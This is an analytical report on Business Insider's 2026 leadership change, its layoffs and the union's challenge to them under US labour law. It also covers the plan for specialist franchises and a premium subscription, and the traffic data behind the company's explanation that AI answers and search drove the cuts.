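Baesler held his first all-staff meeting on 16 June, having already attended more than 100 smaller ones. He said the brand was "stronger than ever", but acknowledged that traffic-based businesses were struggling across the industry. Staff first asked whether to expect stability or further job cuts. Baesler answered that the biggest part of his role was to keep things "as stable as they can be", but warned that every industry was changing rapidly, according to the Status report in Roush (2026), *Assessing the future of Business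 Insider*.

Axel Springer made him permanent chief executive on 4 August. Five weeks later he announced layoffs.

### The September cut and the end of P2

On 10 September, Baesler told staff in a memo that he was reducing the product and technology team, which builds and runs the company's website and apps. He did not say how many people would leave. Although Peng had reported in March that visits were growing, Baesler wrote that "the traffic-driven part of our business has declined" and that the team had to match the business the company was building. He did not mention AI answers. The memo appears in Roush (2026), *Two execs out in Business Insider reorganization*.

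Chief technology officer Harry Hope, who had been at Business Insider for nearly a decade, and chief product officer Jeff Rabb also left. Baesler merged their roles and gave the combined role to Aleksey Baksheyev, who started four days later.

Baesler also ended P2, a project to develop new products and sources of revenue outside the company's main product. The company had invested in it for several years. He wrote that the company had learned a lot from it but would now concentrate on "the core BI experience". He did not name the products or say what they had earned.

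Rabb's background at the magazine The Atlantic suggests what Peng had wanted from this kind of work. He helped lead the magazine's business as it passed a million subscribers and became profitable, and he set up a unit there to experiment with AI. Business Insider expected him to speed up its use of AI and help it work more like a start-up again, according to InPublishing's *Business Insider appoints Jeff Rabb*. As late as April 2026, the company was advertising a product manager's job at $150,000 to $160,000 a year, on a team meant to make the company less dependent on reach, according to Business Insider's *Staff Product Manager* (2026).

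The company was short of revenue and would be unlikely to have closed P2 if it had been earning much. The attempt to replace traffic income with new products had therefore probably not produced a substantial business by September 2026. The products may still have been good, but new products need time to win an audience, as Peng had said in Cannes, and the company was running out of money to keep funding them.

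For example, a site might earn $50,000 a month, spend $45,000 on its existing work and put $5,000 into products that will earn nothing for two years. If a fall in visits cuts its revenue to $45,000, the new products are the easiest thing to give up, because they aren't earning anything yet. Dropping them balances the budget, but in two years the site will still depend on visits. Business Insider was in a worse position, because it was unprofitable even before it closed P2.

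The change of chief executive may also have mattered. P2 was part of Peng's plan, whereas Baesler wanted to earn more from the company's existing journalism and audiences. Selling sponsorships for videos and events requires salespeople and well-known reporters more than engineers. In July, under Baesler, Business Insider had launched a streaming app and a free television channel funded by advertising, Axios reported, so he had not given up on making money outside the website.

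On 16 September, six days after the layoffs, Baesler told the staff that it was "essential to deal with urgency" as the company moved away from its traffic-based model. According to Korach (2026) in *Business Insider's Traffic Tumult*, he gave them internal figures on subscriptions and on search traffic, which had fallen drastically. A month earlier, he had told Tobitt that the website was still "a huge source of audience and also revenue" and that the company would keep investing in it.

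## The December 2026 cuts and the union's challenge

Eleven weeks after telling staff to act with urgency, Baesler made a much larger cut. On the morning of Wednesday 2 December, he told employees in a memo that the plan he and the leadership team had for the company meant "becoming a smaller company". The people leaving that day already knew they were going. The changes also affected staff represented by the Insider Union, and Baesler wrote that the company would "work through the appropriate next steps together". In Britain, the company was still proposing changes under a separate process. Roush published this memo and the two that followed that day.

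Heller sent the newsroom a shorter note. She called the changes a restructuring, said they affected many talented journalists, and promised details of the new organisation later in the day. Neither message gave any reason for the cuts except that there was a plan. Baesler explained the cuts in a second memo, which also described the newsroom's division into Depth and Reach.

### What the company disclosed

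Katz reported that the spokesperson who confirmed the cut of about 25% said the newsroom was losing a smaller share of its jobs than other departments, but would not give figures by department. The company also did not say how many people were leaving.

If the newsroom lost less than 25% of its staff, the rest of the company must have lost more than 25%. For example, if journalists made up half the company and 20% of them lost their jobs, the other half, which includes sales, marketing and technology, would have lost 30%. Business Insider has not published the real proportions, so the difference could be much smaller or larger.

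Losses in one office can also be much heavier than the newsroom average. *Business Insider to cut nearly half of staff in Singapore* (Lim, 2026) reports that the company had nine employees in Singapore and cut nearly half of them. Meghan Morris, who runs the bureau, wrote that the departing reporters and editors had won awards and brought in traffic. The company declined to tell Lim how many people in Singapore were affected, why it had chosen them or whether it had given them notice.

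The December cuts were the third round of 2026. The company had laid off ten journalists in May. In September it laid off more than 20 product and technology staff, none of them in the union's bargaining unit, according to a statement in the NewsGuild of New York's *front page archives*. The December round also included union members, which is why it led to a legal dispute.

### The stated reasons and the headlines

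Baesler wrote under the heading "Why we are changing" that the conditions that built Business Insider had changed because "search and social platforms send less reliable traffic" and AI was answering more questions directly. He said a business built on reach alone had worked in the past but was no longer enough.

He named search, social networks and AI answers together, without ranking them or giving a figure for any. Search and AI answers overlap, because a visit lost to an AI Overview is also a visit lost from search. The decline in social traffic is separate and began earlier. "Less reliable" could mean that traffic is lower, that it changes unpredictably from month to month, or both.

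Stanciuc's headline was "Business Insider to cut 25% of staff as AI answers shrink its traffic", although the article also mentions search and social media. *Business Insider to cut a quarter of staff* (Tilo, 2026) likewise names AI in its headline as the cause of the lost traffic. Katz's headline attributes the cuts to a decline in traffic and doesn't mention AI. It is the closest to the memo because it doesn't single out any of the causes Baesler listed.

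Baesler also wrote that product and engineering staff would "move to an AI-native way of working", Tilo reported. But he was describing the new organisation, not giving a reason for the cuts.

In explaining the cuts, Baesler did not mention that revenue had been expected to fall by a quarter in 2025, that subscriptions had shrunk, or that the company had missed its targets under Peng. Falling traffic may have caused some of these problems, but starting with search engines and AI makes the cuts look more like something that happened to Business Insider than a result of its leaders' decisions.

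### How much smaller the company has become

The three largest cuts since the start of 2024 were 8%, 21% and 25%. Adding them gives 54%, which is too high, because each cut applied to a staff that the previous one had already reduced. The shares that remained have to be multiplied instead:

**0.92 × 0.79 × 0.75 = 0.545**

| Cut | Share of staff cut | Share of early-2024 staff left |
|---|---:|---:|
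| January 2024 | 8% | 92% |
| May 2025 | 21% | 73% |
| December 2026 | 25% | 55% |

By this calculation, Business Insider would have about 55% of the staff it had at the start of 2024. This is a rough estimate because it leaves out new hires, which would raise the figure, as well as smaller rounds of layoffs and departures that were not replaced, which would lower it.

There may have been more of those smaller rounds than the press coverage suggests. Lim reported that the union and its parent, the NewsGuild of New York, called the December cuts "at least the eighth" round since 2023. Six are well documented: those of April 2023, January 2024, May 2025, and May, September and December 2026. The union's count includes at least two others.

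Multiplying the cuts of April 2023, January 2024 and May 2025 in the same way would have left about 65% of the staff, but Ponsford estimated that only about half would remain. The 55% figure may be too high as well if the company has kept leaving vacancies unfilled.

Ponsford's estimate also gives a rough headcount. If 500 people remained after May 2025, and hiring since then matched ordinary departures, the two smaller rounds of 2026 would have reduced the staff to about 470. A 25% cut would then remove nearly 120 jobs and leave about 350. Some of those jobs are in Britain, where the process was still under way. The true number could easily be several dozen higher or lower, since the starting figure was an estimate.

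The cuts have not affected journalists at the same rate as the whole company. Business Insider cut 21% of its staff in May 2025. The union said that day that about 20% of the jobs it represents were lost, but later put the figure at 26% in NewsGuild of New York's *HAPPENING TODAY* (2025). In December 2026, according to the spokesperson, the newsroom was cut less than the rest of the company.

### The staff meeting

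Baesler and other leaders, including the incoming president, Johanna Mayer-Jones, then presented the plan at an all-staff meeting. Status obtained a recording, and *Business Insider union says layoffs are illegal* (Roush, 2026) includes Status's account. One employee sarcastically congratulated everyone getting a promotion or a new job that day, then said the layoffs of union staff were illegal. Management did not respond.

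A correspondent said that the union was negotiating its second contract and that management knew it was illegal to lay off union members during those talks. The correspondent asked Baesler why he had gone ahead and whether he would reverse the decision. Baesler answered that the reorganisation covered all of Business Insider and did not single out "any specific team or any specific role". He said management and the union's leaders were already talking, and suggested that he had confidence in those talks. The correspondent asked again whether he had been aware that the layoffs were illegal.

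Baesler's answer addressed fairness more than law. An employer that spreads cuts across the company can still break the law if it doesn't bargain with the union first. The reference to discussions was more relevant, because the legality of the layoffs depends largely on what the company negotiates before carrying them out. The correspondent also referred to "proposed layoffs of union members", which suggests that those departures may not yet have been final.

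Baesler told Status the same day that making changes that cost people their jobs was "the toughest part of the job" (Korach, 2026, *Business Insider’s Great Contraction*). The union said in its statement that it would "fight these illegal layoffs".

### The union's first contract

Journalists at the company, then called Insider, announced in April 2021 that they had formed a union, and voted 241 to 14 for it. They had been negotiating a first contract for almost two years when the company proposed the April 2023 layoffs. These included 60 union members, a fifth of those the union represented. More than 250 people stopped work for a day in protest. NewsGuild's *Hundreds of Insider workers walk out in protest of proposed layoffs* claimed that layoffs before a first contract are illegal, much as the correspondent did in 2026.

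No court or labour board examined that claim. The two sides bargained instead, and by the start of June they had reduced union layoffs from 60 to roughly 40 and agreed better severance pay, a union steward told Poynter (2023).

The 13-day strike that followed in June was mainly about pay and health insurance. The company had switched staff to a different insurer without the union's agreement, and some had to pay more for less cover. Its chief people officer, Jessica Liebman, said the old insurer had first asked for 34% more, then 17%, while the new one raised premiums by only about 7% on some plans. The union had filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces private-sector union law, which found merit in it and issued a complaint in May 2023. The old insurer's increases were a plausible business reason to switch, but they did not settle whether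 the company should have bargained first.

The strike ended with a three-year contract. The company agreed not to lay off any union members for the rest of 2023 and to pay more than $400,000 towards their health costs, and the two sides settled the insurance dispute, according to NewsGuild's *Insider Union wins historic first contract after 13-days of striking* (2023). The NLRB approved the withdrawal of the charge on 15 June, according to its *Insider Inc* docket, so it never ruled on whether the company had broken the law.

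Management laid off 22 union members in January 2024, less than a month after the ban on layoffs ended. This time the union said it was watching whether management respected the protections it had won, but it did not call the cuts themselves illegal (Roush 2024, *State from Business Insider union on layoffs*). Those protections included at least 24 days' notice, according to The Daily Beast's *Business Insider undergoes yet another brutal round of layoffs*.

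The status of that contract is central to the dispute. Its three-year term, counted from June 2023, would have ended in June 2026. When the Insider Union responded to the May 2026 layoffs, talks on a second contract had already begun, and the union told management to follow "our existing contract". In December it called the layoffs illegal. The change would make sense if the contract had expired in between, but neither side appears to have said publicly whether it expired or they extended it.

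### What US law requires

The National Labor Relations Act requires an employer to bargain in good faith with its employees' union over pay, hours and other working conditions, and to do so before changing them. Neither side has to accept a proposal or make a concession.

In 1962 the Supreme Court ruled that an employer breaks this duty if it changes a working condition on its own while negotiating about it, even if it otherwise bargains honestly. An employer free to do this could impose what the union was trying to prevent. Similarly, when a contract expires, most of its terms stay in force until the two sides sign a new one or reach an impasse, meaning a deadlock after good-faith talks.

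Employers and unions can disagree about what counts as keeping existing terms in place. In 2019 the NLRB dismissed a charge by seven unions against the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, according to Ogletree, a law firm that represents employers. The unions had argued that a 5% annual increase in health insurance premiums was part of the existing terms. The board found that the newspaper did not have to pay the increase after its union contracts had expired.

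The NLRB has long required employers to bargain over layoffs made for economic reasons. The rule is stricter during contract talks, when an employer generally can't go ahead with such layoffs until talks on the whole contract, not just the layoffs, reach an impasse.

The correspondent's claim was therefore too broad, but it has a sound basis. US law does not ban all layoffs during contract talks, but it generally bars an employer from imposing them without the union's agreement before the talks have failed, unless an exception applies.

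The existing contract is probably Business Insider's best argument. If a contract still in force allows layoffs and sets out a procedure, the two sides have already bargained over layoffs, and the company mainly has to follow the procedure. Contracts negotiated by the NewsGuild of New York often require notice, and some require extra severance pay for layoffs out of seniority order, Digiday reported. If the 24-day notice period still applied and began on 2 December, union members' jobs could not end before 26 December.

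If the contract has expired, the company's position is weaker. The NLRB has generally held that a clause letting management act alone ends with the contract unless the two sides agreed otherwise. Business Insider could still argue that the old layoff procedure remains in force, so following it does not change the terms of employment. The union could answer that the procedure covers how the company lays people off, and that the company must still negotiate the decision to do so.

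Another exception concerns changes to the business itself. In 1981 the Supreme Court ruled that a cleaning and maintenance company did not have to bargain over its decision to stop working for a nursing home, though it did have to bargain over the effects on workers, such as severance pay. Business Insider might argue that its reorganisation is a similar change, but this would be more convincing if it had closed a whole line of business. Reducing staff across many departments while still publishing the same website looks more like an ordinary cut in labour costs, which an employer normally has to negotiate.

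The law also allows an employer to act quickly in an emergency. The NLRB accepts this only for sudden events with a major economic effect, and has usually refused to count the loss of important customers or a weak competitive position. Business Insider would struggle to meet that standard, since Peng had warned staff about extreme drops in traffic 18 months earlier. An employer may also go ahead if a union keeps avoiding negotiations, but in May the Insider Union complained that management had offered nothing in negotiations.

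### What the labour board can order

A union starts a case by filing a charge with one of the NLRB's regional offices, which investigates and can issue a complaint if it finds merit. A judge then hears the case, and either side can ask the board's members to review the decision. If the employer refuses to comply with the board's order, the board must ask a federal appeals court to enforce it.

If the board found that Business Insider had unlawfully laid off union members, it could order the company to offer them their jobs back, pay their lost wages and bargain with the union. It cannot impose a fine. If the company had only failed to negotiate over the effects of a lawful decision, the board would usually order limited back pay without requiring the company to offer people their jobs back.

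A ruling can come more than a year after the employer acts. NBCUniversal withdrew pay rises from unionised employees in June 2020, and the board ruled against it in July 2021, according to NewsGuild of New York (2021). The company had to restore the increases, award back pay and negotiate before making other changes. Laid-off journalists can't easily wait that long for their old jobs, and by then the work may have gone to others or disappeared.

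The board's rules could also change before it decided a case. Its expanded Republican majority has begun to overturn precedents, starting with one that gave workers some leeway for outbursts during protected activity, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*. The board cannot overturn Supreme Court rulings, but it could change many of the detailed rules on layoffs, expired contracts and emergencies because it developed them itself.

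The Communications Workers of America, the NewsGuild's parent union, has made a similar complaint against Microsoft. It accuses the company of including more than 400 unionised video game studio employees in mass layoffs without negotiating, and has asked the NLRB to intervene, according to Law360's *CWA Says Microsoft Gutted Game Unions Without Negotiating*. A ruling in that case could indicate how the current board would treat Business Insider, although the contracts and the stage of negotiations may differ.

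By 5 December, news outlets had not reported a formal charge over the Business Insider layoffs. The union has six months to file one. It may gain more by negotiating in the meantime, as it did in 2023, when it saved about 20 of the 60 jobs without a ruling.

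## The plan for a smaller company: specialist franchises and a premium subscription

Baesler is reorganising the company around the plan in his second memo of 2 December while the union contests the layoffs. He wrote that business news has split between established newsrooms, which have high standards but a distant relationship with their audience, and independent insiders, who have loyal followings but no newsroom. He wants Business Insider to combine the two, with "voices people follow backed by a newsroom they trust", according to the memo in Roush.

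### Depth and Reach

Depth publishes the franchises. Each franchise covers one subject, is led by well-known journalists and is meant to run across the web, newsletters, video and events. The Depth team also covers careers, leadership, the economy, media and technology for ordinary subscribers. Reach publishes breaking news, personal essays and first-person stories for the general audience. The long video documentaries will serve both.

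Baesler wrote that Reach introduces people to Business Insider and "brings in meaningful revenue". Korach describes it as a funnel for the premium subscriptions.

Business Insider had launched seven franchises by December, alongside its daily flagship, BI Today:

| Product | Lead journalists |
|---|---|
| AI Insider | Ali Barr |
| CMO Insider | Lara O'Reilly and Lucia Moses |
| Hedge Fund Insider | Bradley Saacks |
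| Legal AI Insider | Melia Robinson |
| Markets Insider | Joe Ciolli |
| Small Business Insider | Kathleen Elkins |
| VC Insider | Ben Bergman and Katie Roof |
| BI Today (flagship) | Dan DeFrancesco |

CMO Insider, for chief marketing officers, was already running in August. That month, Baesler told Tobitt that the franchises partly combine existing coverage and add a journalist to front it. Markets Insider, for example, includes First Trade, a daily newsletter the company already published. Reusing coverage can make a franchise cheap to start, but putting that coverage under a new name doesn't give readers more reporting.

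The company will add a premium subscription in the first quarter of 2027, with scoops, features and analysis on technology, media and finance. It will build on subscriber-only newsletters. Baesler has not announced a price. He told Tobitt that the current subscription is priced for consumers and that publishers can charge professionals much more for information they can't get elsewhere. Professionals often spend their employer's money, and one useful fact can be worth more to them than a year's subscription.

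### Selling sponsorship instead of page views

Baesler wants to replace much of the advertising that depends on page views with what he calls "cross-media partnerships". A sponsor might pay one agreed price for its name on a newsletter and a video series, plus a place at an event. Who the readers are then matters more than their number. At $5 per thousand impressions, a publisher earns $250 for showing an advertisement 50,000 times, while a software company might pay many times that to have breakfast with 50 marketing chiefs.

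The best evidence so far comes from Cannes Lions, the advertising industry's annual festival. CMO Insider helped the company sell four times as much sponsorship there in 2026 as in 2025, Tobitt reported. The events included a CMO Insider breakfast and a round table for communications chiefs, and the sponsors included PayPal, LinkedIn and the consulting firm BCG. Baesler gave no amounts, so the total may still be small. Marketing executives also buy advertising, so the other franchises may be harder to sell to sponsors.

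Sponsorship has its own risks. Sponsors can cut their budgets in a weak economy, and Peng blamed clients' difficulties for the April 2023 layoffs. Much of the audience that Baesler wants to sell to sponsors is on services the company does not control. He counts 38 million YouTube subscribers and 234 million followers on social networks, though many of these people probably follow more than one account. YouTube could reduce that audience by changing its recommendations, as Facebook did when it changed its news feed in 2018.

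### The new leaders

Tracy Connor leads Depth and Steve Russolillo leads Reach. Both are now deputy editors-in-chief and report to Heller.

Johanna Mayer-Jones will join as president in January and run advertising, marketing, business development, events and video. She built advertising businesses at The Washington Post, The Atlantic and The Wall Street Journal, then spent a year helping independent creators and new media companies earn more. Ken Blom, formerly BuzzFeed's chief business officer, became head of growth on 2 December after advising Business Insider's revenue team for several months. He oversees commercial data, revenue strategy and shopping commissions, and will report to Mayer-Jones.

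David Döpfner will lead subscriptions, strategy and operations, according to Stanciuc. He is the son of Mathias Döpfner, the chief executive of Business Insider's owner, Axel Springer. Lars Kahl, who took over subscriptions after the previous head left in late 2025, is moving to another job within Axel Springer's network. Döpfner will be the third head of subscriptions in little more than a year, and he has less than four months to launch the premium tier on time.

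### What AI answers can still replace

Baesler defends the plan by arguing that original reporting, expertise, live experiences and trusted journalists keep their value when AI answers questions directly. This is most convincing for events, because reading an AI summary of a panel discussion doesn't give a fund manager the chance to meet an investor.

Scoops are less protected from chatbots once other outlets retell them, but some readers will still pay to know first. If Hedge Fund Insider reports that a star trader is leaving a rival, a fund that reads the story at once can call the trader that morning. A summary the next day is worth much less. Advice on how to register a company or find a lender stays useful for months, and a chatbot can supply much of it, so Small Business Insider is probably less protected than the franchises on hedge funds and venture capital.

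A paywall doesn't solve this completely. Unless Axel Springer keeps the premium articles out of its agreement with OpenAI, ChatGPT could summarize some of them for people who don't subscribe.

Reach is more exposed because it still needs search engines and social networks to bring in readers. If Reach loses visits, the company loses advertising now and potential subscribers later. BI Today offers some protection, since its newsletter goes by email to more than a million subscribers.

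### Puck and the problem of sharing revenue

Baesler plans to introduce a model in 2027 that lets lead journalists share in the value their franchise generates. He did not define "value", which could mean revenue, profit or new subscriptions, and journalists' incentives would differ in each case. For example, a journalist who receives part of the sponsorship revenue has a financial reason to avoid upsetting sponsors, some of which may be companies the franchise covers. The company would also have to negotiate the formula for unionized staff, because it affects their pay.

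The closest model is Puck, an American company founded in 2021 that hires well-known reporters to write newsletters and sells them as one subscription. Its reporters get shares in the company and part of its revenue, according to The Verge's *Can Puck’s CEO reinvent the news business for the influencer age?* (2026). Digiday reported that Puck has also paid them bonuses for subscribers their articles attract or retain.

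As Puck's newsletters grew, it became harder to decide who had earned a bonus. Digiday asked what happens when one reporter's article attracts a subscriber through a newsletter that another reporter runs. Puck's chief executive, Sarah Personette, said that the reporter who runs the newsletter gets separate benefits as a "franchise manager" and that contributors should get bonuses too.

Business Insider will face a larger version of this problem. Suppose a reader discovers the site through a Reach essay, signs up for BI Today and subscribes a month later to read a scoop in VC Insider. If the company credits only the last article, the VC Insider journalists get all the reward, even though the reader might not have subscribed without the Reach essay. Baesler's memo offers the share only to franchise leads, so the people who bring in new readers may have little reason to help the franchises.

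Puck's results are encouraging, but the company is small. Fischer and Primack (2026) report in *Puck in advanced talks with RedBird for a deal* that when Puck bought Air Mail, another newsletter company, in October 2025, it was on track for more than $20 million in annual revenue and had nearly 50,000 paying subscribers. Neither company was profitable. The investment research firm Sacra puts Puck's 2023 revenue at over $10 million, so revenue had roughly doubled in two years. Most of it came from advertising and sponsorship, which supports Baesler's view that a specialist audience is valuable to sponsors. It also means that even Puck did not support itself on subscriptions alone.

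Business Insider expected $120 million in revenue for 2025, about six times as much as Puck. If around 350 people remain after the December cuts and each costs $150,000 a year, staff alone will cost more than $50 million. Franchises that together brought in as much revenue as Puck would pay for less than half of that.

Investors nevertheless value Puck highly. On 24 November 2026, the investment firm RedBird Capital completed a deal to become its lead investor, at a reported valuation of about $250 million. Employees with vested shares or options could sell part of their holdings, according to *Puck Finalizes Investment Deal With RedBird Capital* (Katz, 2026). Puck's reporters can therefore profit if the whole company becomes more valuable. Business Insider belongs to a group with no announced plan to sell it, so its journalists would probably have to rely on cash payments.

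Puck is also using its new backing to compete for well-known writers. A week after the deal closed, it bought Fresh Hell, former Vanity Fair editor Tina Brown's newsletter, which has more than 100,000 subscribers (Katz, 2026, *Puck Acquires Tina Brown's 'Fresh Hell' Newsletter*).

### When a star journalist leaves

A journalist whom Business Insider makes famous can also leave and start a newsletter on Substack, which lets writers sell subscriptions directly to readers and takes 10% of the revenue. A writer with 3,000 subscribers paying $100 a year would take in $300,000 and keep $270,000 after Substack's share. The writer would have to pay for card fees, health insurance, editing and legal advice out of that, but would not have to share the rest with an employer.

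Some publications on Substack have become much larger. Sacra's *The Free Press at $20M/year* estimates that The Free Press, founded by the journalist Bari Weiss, earned about $20 million a year from 170,000 paying subscribers. *Lachlan Cartwright matches 'legacy media' salary one year in with own newsbrand* (Brooker, February 2026) reports that Cartwright's Breaker, a smaller New York newsletter about media and power, became profitable within a year, mainly through subscriptions. Such examples make leaving look safer than it is, because newsletters that fail get less attention.

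Substack has also struggled to keep writers. It paid prominent writers to quit their jobs and start newsletters, which left it with negative revenue of $5.2 million in 2021, according to Sacra. The more a newsletter earns, the more its writer can save by moving to a platform with lower fees.

Business Insider has some protection against departures because it named its franchises after subjects. If Saacks left, someone else could run Hedge Fund Insider. But subscribers who trusted Saacks might leave too, and replacing a specialist's sources takes years. Giving specialists a generous share of the revenue would make departures less likely but leave less money for the rest of the newsroom. After repeated layoffs, staff may also value the promise of a future share less than they would at a more stable company.

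### What Politico's subscriptions required

Axel Springer already owns Politico, which it bought in 2021 and which sells expensive subscriptions to professionals. Politico launched the subscription service, Politico Pro, in 2011. Fortune (2015) described it as combining breaking news alerts with detailed policy reporting on subjects such as technology, health care and energy.

Two years after the launch, Pro had 1,000 subscribing organisations, representing 7,000 people, and 96% renewed each year. Group subscriptions started at about $8,000, according to Nieman Lab's *Politico Pro grows to 1,000 subscribing orgs, moves into print*. At that price, Pro would have earned about $8 million a year, or more than $1,100 per person, compared with $149 for an ordinary Business Insider subscription. Base subscriptions to Pro still cost several thousand dollars in July 2026, according to an Adweek report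 quoted by Roush (2026).

Subscriptions at Politico Europe rose from 30% of revenue in 2016 to just under half, close to the share at Politico in the US, according to Digiday's *Half of Politico Europe's revenues come from paid subscriptions*. Semafor reported that under Axel Springer, Politico has focused even more on its premium products.

Pro sells information that its customers need for their work, since a lobbyist who misses a change to a bill can lose a client. Providing it takes many specialists. *Politico says merger of energy teams has boosted Iran war coverage* (Tobitt, 2026) reported that Politico had 73 reporters on energy and the environment alone in April 2026. Business Insider's entire newsroom had about 250 people in May, before two rounds of cuts, and it is dividing Depth among seven franchises as well as general coverage. Baesler told Tobitt that later franchises would cover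 "even deeper niches", which would spread the staff more thinly unless the company hires.

Large customers bring another risk. In early 2025 Politico became the target of a political dispute over government spending on its subscriptions. According to Fortune (2025), 38 House Republicans had spent over $300,000 on Politico in the first nine months of 2024. Business Insider would sell mostly to companies, which are less exposed to such disputes but can cancel to save money.

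Politico may also compete with Business Insider for customers. In January 2026, when it cut 3% of its staff, it announced a new subscription for hedge funds, private equity firms, banks and asset managers, according to TheWrap's *Politico Lays Off 3% of Staff, Offers Buyouts to Several Newsroom Divisions*. Politico sells these customers news about policy, while Hedge Fund Insider covers the industry itself, so a fund might buy both. Axel Springer could sell the two together, but two of its sales teams could also end up approaching the same fund separately.

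### How many subscribers would replace lost advertising

Losing $10 million a year in advertising would cut Business Insider's revenue by about 8% of its expected 2025 total. If 70% of that total was fully sensitive to traffic, a 12% fall in visits would be enough to cause the loss. If that share was only half as sensitive, it would take a 24% fall.

Suppose also that a fifth of each subscription payment goes on card fees, marketing and customer service. The number of new subscribers needed is then:

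**subscribers needed = lost advertising ÷ (annual price × 0.8)**

| Annual price | Kept per subscription | New subscriptions needed |
|---|---:|---:|
| $149, the current subscription | $119 | 83,900 |
| $500, an assumed premium price | $400 | 25,000 |
| $1,000, an assumed professional price | $800 | 12,500 |
| $8,000, an early Politico Pro group subscription | $6,400 | 1,560 |

At a price of $500, the company would need about half as many subscribers as Puck had after four years. It would reach that number if 2.5% of the million people who receive the BI Today newsletter bought the premium tier. That seems possible, but many of those readers signed up for a free general newsletter and have no professional use for news about hedge funds.

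The target rises if the buyers already subscribe. Someone who moves from the $149 subscription to the $500 one adds only $351, and the company keeps about $281 of that. It would then need about 35,600 subscribers to upgrade, more than a quarter of the 135,000 it had at the end of 2025.

If the company also had to hire 20 specialist reporters at $150,000 each to make the tier worth buying, it would have to cover $13 million, which would take 32,500 new subscribers at $500.

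The company would also have to replace subscribers who cancel. With 25,000 subscribers and a quarter leaving each year, it would need 6,250 new ones annually to keep the total steady. At Politico Pro's early renewal rate, it would need 1,000. Business Insider's existing subscriptions fell by a net of about 15,000 in 2025.

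## Whether the traffic figures support the company's explanation

The case for Baesler's premium subscription rests largely on the idea that the free visits Business Insider has lost won't come back. He blamed search engines, social networks and AI answers for the loss. Published traffic figures confirm the loss, but many of the visits disappeared before AI Overviews existed, and since then Business Insider has lost more than most of its rivals.

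### Business Insider's visits since 2020

Press Gazette ranks the biggest news sites every month using Similarweb's estimates. Business Insider's visits for several months of 2024 appear in Press Gazette's *Top 50 news websites in the US* (2025) and Press Gazette's *Top 50 news websites in the world* (2024). Adding Ponsford's figure for 2020, Darcy's for September 2025 and two later ones from Press Gazette gives this record:

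| Monthly visits, in millions | United States | Worldwide |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2020 | – | about 160 |
| January 2024 | 74.4 | 107.7 |
| September 2024 | about 73 | 104 |
| October 2024 | 64.3 | 93.6 |
| January 2025 | 56.8 | – |
| September 2025 | – | 64.4 |
| June 2026 | 30.9 | – |

The American figure for September 2024 follows from October's total and the 11.8% drop between the two months. The June 2026 figure probably also comes from Similarweb.

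Similarweb changed its model in mid-2024 and sometimes revises old estimates. Press Gazette first reported 385.7 million American visits to The New York Times for July 2024. Its figure for July 2025 was 462 million, down 7% from a year earlier, according to Search Engine Land's *News site traffic is shrinking* (2025). That implies about 497 million visits in July 2024. Similarweb has also changed how it counts visits to the BBC, as Brooker (2026) notes in *World’s biggest news websites ranking*.

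The estimates for Business Insider seem steadier. Press Gazette reported that the site's American visits fell by 25% between January 2024 and January 2025, and the two published totals give a fall of 24%. A revision of a few per cent would not change the overall trend, because American visits fell by 52% between October 2024 and June 2026.

The decline continued into the autumn. In October 2026, Business Insider had one of the largest year-on-year traffic losses among the world's 50 biggest English-language news sites, according to *NYT traffic gains 11%* (Rijo, 2026). Baesler was therefore right to tell staff in September that the traffic-dependent part of the business had declined.

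### Before and after AI Overviews

The figure that journalists quote most often, a 55% fall in Business Insider's search visits, covers April 2022 to April 2025. AI Overviews launched in May 2024, 25 months into that 36-month period. If search visits had fallen by the same percentage every month, 43 of the 55 percentage points would have been lost before the launch. The real decline was probably less even, but Simonetti and Blunt gave only the two end points, so their figure doesn't measure how much AI Overviews contributed.

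Other publishers had losses similar to Business Insider's over those three years. Simonetti and Blunt reported that HuffPost lost just over half of its search visits and The Washington Post nearly half.

Total visits fell by about a third between 2020 and January 2024, from 160 million to 107.7 million, although the pandemic and a presidential election made 2020 a high starting point. Visits then barely changed until September 2024, four months after AI Overviews launched. They began to fall steeply in October, and by September 2025 they had dropped another 38%.

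That timing fits the AI explanation reasonably well, because Google was showing AI answers on more and more searches. It also fits several changes particular to the company. Heller took over the newsroom that autumn and moved it towards original reporting, which left fewer new pages for search engines to find. In November, Google extended its site reputation policy.

AI Overviews are unlikely to explain Business Insider's fall in traffic in October 2024. Nearly four in five of the 50 biggest American news sites gained visits as the election approached, while Business Insider had the third-steepest fall. Business news in general was not losing readers, since visits to Forbes rose 4.7% in the United States and visits to Yahoo Finance rose 7.3% worldwide. One month is weak evidence, but AI Overviews affected all these sites, so the cause was more likely something at Business Insider.

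### Peng's report of growth in early 2026

On 6 March 2026, Peng told staff that visits had grown year on year in both January and February, according to the memo in Roush. Return visits had also grown, she wrote, "even as Google's AI Overviews have reduced traffic across publishers". She credited the newsroom's original reporting for the growth. She wrote that other outlets were citing Business Insider 47% more often, but gave no percentage for visits.

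Only 11 of the 50 biggest news sites in the US had more visits in February 2026 than a year earlier, and 30 had double-digit losses, according to Media Confidential's *February's Top 50 U.S. News Websites Are* (2026), a summary of Press Gazette's ranking. The Sun, Al Jazeera and The Guardian had the largest gains.

Peng's claim is difficult to reconcile with Similarweb's estimates. In October 2024, Americans made about 69% of Business Insider's visits. If that share held, about 44 million of the site's 64.4 million visits in September 2025 came from the United States. To beat the 56.8 million of January 2025, U.S. visits would have had to grow by 28% in the four months to January 2026, then fall by 46% in the next five to reach 30.9 million in June.

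Such swings can happen. Business Insider's visits from the United States rose 21% between December 2023 and January 2024, and ABC News lost 65% of its visits in a single month in early 2026. Business Insider had also removed most of its paywall in November 2025, which gave readers more reason to return. Peng may have used the company's own records or included visits from other countries.

Her claim could therefore be true, but the published figures do not confirm it. If visits did grow, free access is at least as likely to be the reason as the original reporting she credited.

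### The decline across the industry

Tobitt found that visits to the 50 biggest American news sites fell 37%, from 4.9 billion in July 2024 to 3.1 billion in July 2026. But July 2024 was an exceptional month for news, because a gunman shot Donald Trump, Joe Biden ended his re-election campaign and the Paris Olympics opened. The same sites had 4 billion visits in July 2023, so the decline from then to July 2026 is about 22%.

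However, the comparison probably understates the decline among the sites that were big in 2024. Tobitt chose the sites that were biggest in July 2026 and traced them backwards, which excludes any that had lost enough readers to drop out of the top 50.

Visits were still falling long after the election, so its end does not explain the whole decline. TechCentral.ie (2026) reported a weighted fall of 13% for American news sites in the year to May 2026. For British sites the fall was 26%, and none of the top 20 gained visits.

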